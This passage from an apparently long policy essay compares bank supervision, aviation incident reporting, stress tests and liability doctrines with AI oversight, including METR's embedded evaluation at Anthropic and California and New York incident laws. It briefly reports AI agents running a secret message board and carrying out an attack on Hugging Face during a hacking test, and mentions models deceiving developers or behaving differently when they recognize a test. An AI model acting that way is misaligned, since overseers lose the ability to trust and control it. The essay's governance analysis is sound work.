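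Supervisors can also be too lenient. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers linked the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to having fewer resources. They found no evidence that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. If this is right, banning state supervisors from taking such jobs wouldn't have made them much stricter.

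Supervisors who work alongside bankers may come to think like them. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve commissioned a confidential review from the finance professor David Beim, who interviewed its staff. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Supervisors who work inside a bank can also miss problems. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, although roughly 65 examiners from one federal agency worked at the bank.

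Supervisors had found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had told the bank about the problems but had not forced it to fix them in time.

### Reports from pilots and employees

Outsiders can miss things that ordinary staff see every day. In 1974 a TWA crew flying to an airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots about the problem, but nobody had warned the pilots at TWA.

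The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report dangerous events to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation that she reports within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has collected more than two million reports and sends out alerts about the hazards it finds.

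No experiment has tested whether incident reporting prevents crashes, and flying became safer for many other reasons too. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that American airlines improved after near misses with obvious signs of danger but not after those that looked harmless. A reporting system can record near misses that look harmless, but someone still has to recognize that they matter.

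A similar system for AI might have helped OpenAI in 2026. If the team that noticed the agents' message board in May had filed a report in a shared database, the responders in June and July could have found it, and so could other companies. But companies may not want to share these reports with rivals, and strange behavior may look harmless at first.

Whistleblowers need more protection than pilots who report honest mistakes, including their own, because whistleblowers accuse other people, often their bosses. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, the media 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

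Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became known, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to speak up. In health care, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap is large, although health care also differs in other ways.

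The study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew something and kept quiet. Rewards also work best for offenses that lead to a fine the whistleblower can share. An AI researcher who thinks her company is about to train an uncontrollable model may be right without anyone having broken the law. She may also own shares that would lose value if she spoke up.

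### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei compared embedded evaluators with resident bank supervisors. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have desks and equipment at the company and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do.

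Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 shortly before the September essay, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

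METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

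METR's access also let the public learn of an estimate that Anthropic had left out. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two, with a higher figure plausible. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Both versions may have been accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

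The public still has to take much of METR's work on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evaluators judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rivals move faster. METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it described the missing evidence where it could. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. Evaluators with deeper access seem to see more information that they can't publish.

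The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the AI race. But the redactions are also convenient for Anthropic, because they prevent outsiders from checking whether it is moving too fast. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the redacted details public.

This table compares the arrangements at Anthropic with those in Gujarat:

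| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, treatment | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The factory | Random assignment | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic, with Accenture's agreement |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | Donors; AI companies provide free use of models | Anthropic |
| Who rechecks the work? | Nobody | Engineers, at random | No regular system | No regular system |
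| Who can act on a bad report? | The regulator | The regulator | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic |

METR is more financially independent than the old Gujarat auditors were. It relies on donations, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Accenture, a consulting firm, looks more like the old system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has a lot of business to lose. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet.

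Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company socially, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

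METR's critical reviews are evidence against the view that these ties keep it quiet. The point about authority is harder to answer because METR, unlike bank supervisors, can't order the company it reviews, Anthropic, to change anything. It can publish many of its findings, though, while bank supervisors usually keep theirs secret.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by Amodei in June 2026, proposes that either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects test the most powerful models. The government could then block a dangerous release. This would be closer to the arrangement in Gujarat, especially if companies paid into a common fund and someone other than the company assigned the evaluators. But few organizations are qualified and there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so even random assignment would often send evaluators to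 people they know. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on funding, access and independence by December 15.

### California and New York

State laws already require AI companies to disclose some safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, since a model can do damage inside a company before it goes on sale.

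New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow the California law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a company to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an AI office inside the state department that regulates banks and insurers.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers certain events that cause death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behavior. An aviation-style system would call for a report on the Hugging Face attack, but under California's definition OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack doesn't qualify, since nobody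 was hurt, the damage was small and the agents were taking a hacking test.

SB 53 also prohibits companies from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and must pass those concerns on to officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors therefore receive the reports by default, without having to ask.

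However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices strange behavior while fixing a server might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. Neither law pays a reward, though Dyck and colleagues' results suggest that money encourages employees to speak up.

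Congress could still override parts of both laws. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas, but lawmakers haven't settled the question.

Both deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident, a weakness that Congress could also copy. OpenAI took a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so even a 72-hour deadline could have left regulators uninformed for ten days. A company that monitored its tests more closely would have had to report sooner, and one that didn't monitor them at all might never have had to.

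## Institutions that tie risk information to a decision

TEPCO's managers had the tsunami estimate for almost three years, and Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. In both cases the warning reached people who could have acted on it. Someone who has read a report can still decide that the test was flawed, that the problem can wait or that rivals would gain too much from a delay. Some institutions try to prevent this by deciding part of the response before anyone knows the result, or by penalizing people who ignore the result.

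### Judging before knowing the stakes

In Babcock's negotiation experiment, people were much less biased if they read the case before learning which side they were on. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) tested whether people would choose this order for themselves, in experiments with more than 9,000 participants.

Each participant advised a client on two products. Product A had a 60 percent chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80 percent chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40 percent chance. The adviser saw one random draw from B and would earn a 15-cent commission for recommending a specific one of the two products. If the draw paid nothing, B was 75 percent likely to be bad and had only a 50 percent chance of paying the client, so A was the better choice. An adviser whose commission was for B then had to choose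 between recommending the better product and earning the 15 cents.

In such conflicts, 79 percent of advisers who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the draw first. Both groups had the same information by the time they gave their advice. Showing the draw and the commission together did no more to reduce these recommendations than showing the commission first. The effect of the order was about the same when the researchers multiplied the payments by ten or a hundred.

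Many advisers didn't want this protection. When the choice was free, 55 percent of participants who said they worked in finance, insurance or law asked to see the draw first. Among general participants, 30 percent paid to see the draw first when that cost a third of the commission, and 41 percent paid to see the commission first when that order carried the same charge. Advisers who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want the commission first. The researchers sometimes overrode people's choices. Those who wanted the commission first gave self-serving advice about 10 percentage points less often when they had to see the draw first, which is a reason to make that order compulsory.

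An AI executive can't forget that a delay would cost her company money, but she could ask outside experts to judge a written description of a test result without telling them which company's model it concerns or which release depends on it. The experts might guess the company, because there are so few frontier companies. And in the experiment, most advisers who saw the draw first still chose the commission over the client.

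### Risk officers

Another approach is to give someone inside the company the job of resisting excessive risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power such people had at 74 large American banking companies. Their index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether she was among its five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

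Banks that scored higher in 2006 held fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities and had fewer bad loans during the 2007–2008 crisis. Over a longer period, a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's score was associated with a fall of about 0.6 standard deviations in its tail risk, measured by how far its shares fell on the stock market's worst days. In the version published in 2013, which covers 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger risk management also earned higher returns on their assets.

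Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officers might have little effect. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years. But a newly cautious chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the bank's mortgage securities in the same year.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the crisis, allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these with banks that already had them, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below. Neither requirement reduced risk, and one comparison gave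 weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

The two studies are compatible, because one measured how much power risk managers had and the other measured only whether they existed. A bank can hire a risk officer to satisfy the law and then ignore her. The White House Accord similarly requires each AI company to have an internal team that checks its controls and a board committee that receives reports. The evidence from banks suggests that the team and committee will do little unless the head of the team has real power, for example by holding the same rank as the executives who sell the product.

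### Bank stress tests

Bank stress tests give bad results a consequence that managers can't argue away. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much large American banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020, these estimates have helped determine each bank's capital buffer, the extra shareholders' money it must hold to absorb losses.

Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 4.5 percent of its risk-adjusted assets, plus a buffer of 4 percent. If its capital falls from 8.5 to 7 percent, it can pay out no more than 40 percent of its recent profits in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. At 5.5 percent or below, it can pay out almost nothing. The managers lose part of their bonuses even if they think the test was unfair.

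Banks have adapted to the tests. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter on which the test was based and mostly let them fall afterwards. Regulators can also let a test become outdated. Before the financial crisis, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published its stress test in full. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's main estimates and assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies passed, and the government had to rescue them in 2008. The Federal Reserve kept more of its models secret, but after banks sued, it proposed in October 2025 to publish them. Publishing them would be fairer to the banks but would also make the tests easier to prepare for.

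This weakness is worse in AI tests, because a company can train a model on a test it knows about, and the model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. Regulators also have data on past recessions but none on AI catastrophes. The graded penalties seem easier to copy. A moderately bad result could limit a model to fewer users or require a person to approve its actions, and only a very bad one would stop training. If the only penalty is a long pause, executives have a strong reason to find fault with any result that would trigger it.

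### Willful blindness

The law can also remove the reward for ignorance by treating people who deliberately avoid finding out as if they knew. In the leading American case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its appearance. The fryer came from a foreign market, so it had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers to an American company.

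SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging others to infringe its patent, which requires knowledge of the infringement. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that willful blindness was enough, and set two requirements:

- The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- She must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

Willful blindness differs from recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which is not knowing of such a risk when one should have. The justices could see no reason for Pentalpha to mislead its own lawyer except so that it could deny knowledge later.

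Both requirements are hard to prove against an AI executive. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her model is dangerous, she doesn't believe the danger is highly probable. If she never orders a test, she may not have taken any deliberate action. A prosecutor would have a better case if she strongly suspected that a model had deceived its testers and told staff to delete the records before an auditor arrived. The doctrine also helps only where liability under an existing law depends on knowledge, and often no law forbids training a dangerous model.

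Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that willful blindness isn't knowledge, because a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, since people have different reasons for not looking.

### Directors' duty to monitor

Company directors can be liable for failing to look for serious risks, even if they didn't suspect a particular problem. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of such risks. They can also be liable if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court made clear that directors are liable for these failures only if they knew they were neglecting their duty.

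The court applied this rule to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people died after listeria spread through the company's factories, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The board had no food safety committee, no regular reports from managers on food safety and no schedule for discussing it, according to a summary on JD Supra. Blue Bell argued that it followed federal monitoring rules, but this didn't show that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety. The court let the shareholders' suit go ahead.

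*Marchand* seemed to make such suits easier. Judges let the suit proceed in four of the first nine decisions after it, according to Richards Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw*. But *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman 2025), which examined every Delaware decision of this kind, found that judges rarely hold directors liable. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025, and may have been the first against directors of a public company to get that far, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled during the trial, according to *Case Study* by Scott+Scott, the plaintiffs' lawyers.

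Shareholders usually have to show bad faith before they can question anyone under oath, so they depend on minutes and other company records. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) describes a suit against Boeing's directors over a door plug that failed in flight in 2024. The shareholders argued that the board's many updates on manufacturing risks were warnings it had ignored. The judge dismissed the case in August 2026, refusing to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. If she had agreed with the shareholders, boards would have had a reason to ask for fewer reports. But under her decision, directors who receive plenty of reports and do too little about them are fairly safe as long as they act in good faith, so the duty of oversight gives boards more reason to ask about a risk than to reduce it.

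Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* says that no court has yet applied *Marchand* to self-improving AI, but argues that safety could count as critical for a company whose main product depends on such AI. However, Delaware judges rejected a similar claim over the 2020 cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, because they seldom hold directors liable for ordinary business risks when nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 could strengthen a claim against an AI company's board by turning some safety measures into legal duties.

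Lawsuits also come too late to prevent the first disaster, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obey future safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

A pre-set threshold resembles the better order in the advice experiment, because a company decides what would count as dangerous before it knows which model will be affected. This protection disappears if the company can change the threshold after an inconvenient result.

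Suppose obeying a threshold would delay a model and cost a company $200 million. Openly breaking the rule would cost $500 million in lost trust, but rewriting it first would cost only $50 million, because the company could give reasons for the change. The company will therefore rewrite the rule, so in practice the threshold can only cause delays that cost less than $50 million.

Companies have changed their rules at convenient times. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that it held to its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude some threats from insiders. It later dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since nobody knew enough in 2023 to write good thresholds for 2026.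 A company could still revise its rules, but not relax them for a model about to be released, if stricter rules applied immediately and looser ones only after six months. Its board could repeal the six-month rule, though, unless the company had to answer to someone outside for the change.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly ties risk information to decisions. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, companies that sign must define levels of risk in advance and state which ones they consider acceptable. They must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean withholding or withdrawing the model. They send their safety frameworks, and any changes, to the EU's AI Office.

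The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and can order a model off the European market. Companies still propose their own risk levels, so the code's effect depends heavily on whether officials are willing to reject weak ones.

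### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model.
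- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company must admit them.
- **A speed limit:** a company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier:** AI's capabilities should not advance faster than the work of making it safe.

Amodei would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This power would connect the first three principles to a decision. The waiting period, by contrast, applies even when every test looks reassuring, so an executive can't avoid it by disputing a result, although she could claim that a new model isn't much more capable than the last.

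Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports most of this but thinks it would gain too little time. Using its model, the group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. The six-week delay to Anthropic's training run gains only two or three days, because other research continues. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they show that a pause can delay AI progress by much less than its own length.

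Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to pace development. Amodei favors blocking models whose capabilities exceed what their safety measures can handle, whereas Lifland would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, so a limit on it would leave less opportunity for motivated discounting. But it would slow safe research as well as dangerous research.

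In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The November proposals partly answer this objection, since officials would decide what to block. But Congress hasn't passed them, so the companies still decide for themselves.

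### Rules that bind every rival

A company that believes a bad safety result may still go ahead because it expects its rivals to. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is only slightly ahead cuts safety so far that disaster becomes likely. A law requiring a safety level of at least 0.8 from every team would cap the risk in the model at 20 percent, however close the race. Teams would not have to trust each other's promises, but inspectors would have to measure safety, which is much harder with real AI than in the model.

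Such a rule might also reduce motivated discounting, because an executive loses less by admitting that her model is dangerous if she knows her rivals must also wait 90 days.

American law can't bind Chinese companies. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions first. Both could be right about the next few months, because the United States could delay briefly without China even if it couldn't do so for years.

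Companies can't easily solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products could well be one, even if the aim is safety. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. EU law also restricts such agreements, though it allows some whose benefits reach consumers.

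This caution is reasonable, since the leading AI companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high and newcomers out. Companies can share test methods and incident reports with less legal risk than agreeing on release dates would carry. They can also lobby together for a law. If Congress imposed the waiting period, companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. Congress could also exempt a supervised safety agreement from the Sherman Act.

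### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause of inaction | Design that addresses it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance out of dread | Deliver results without being asked; plan the response beforehand | Moderate for delivery, from HIV testing; little for planning |
| Strategic ignorance | Deliver results by default; make directors and executives liable for not looking | Strong in the laboratory for defaults; weak for liability, which courts rarely impose |
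| Motivated discounting | Judge the evidence before knowing the stakes; attach automatic, graded penalties to bad results | Good in the laboratory for judging first; mixed for penalties, because banks prepare for the tests |
| Normalcy bias | Stop after a severe alert unless staff can quickly show it is false | Weak; it fits the near-miss experiments, but nobody has tested the rule |
| Race incentive | Laws or treaties that bind every rival, with inspections | Strong in theory; little direct evidence |
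| Honest disagreement | Agree in advance which results would change the decision; have a second team repeat the tests | Good for measurements such as factory emissions; weak for forecasts of catastrophe |
| Calculated talk | Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays | Strong for pollution, from a randomized trial; untested in AI |
| Limits of time and attention | Short summaries that name an action; a risk officer with real power | Moderate for short briefings; mixed for risk officers |
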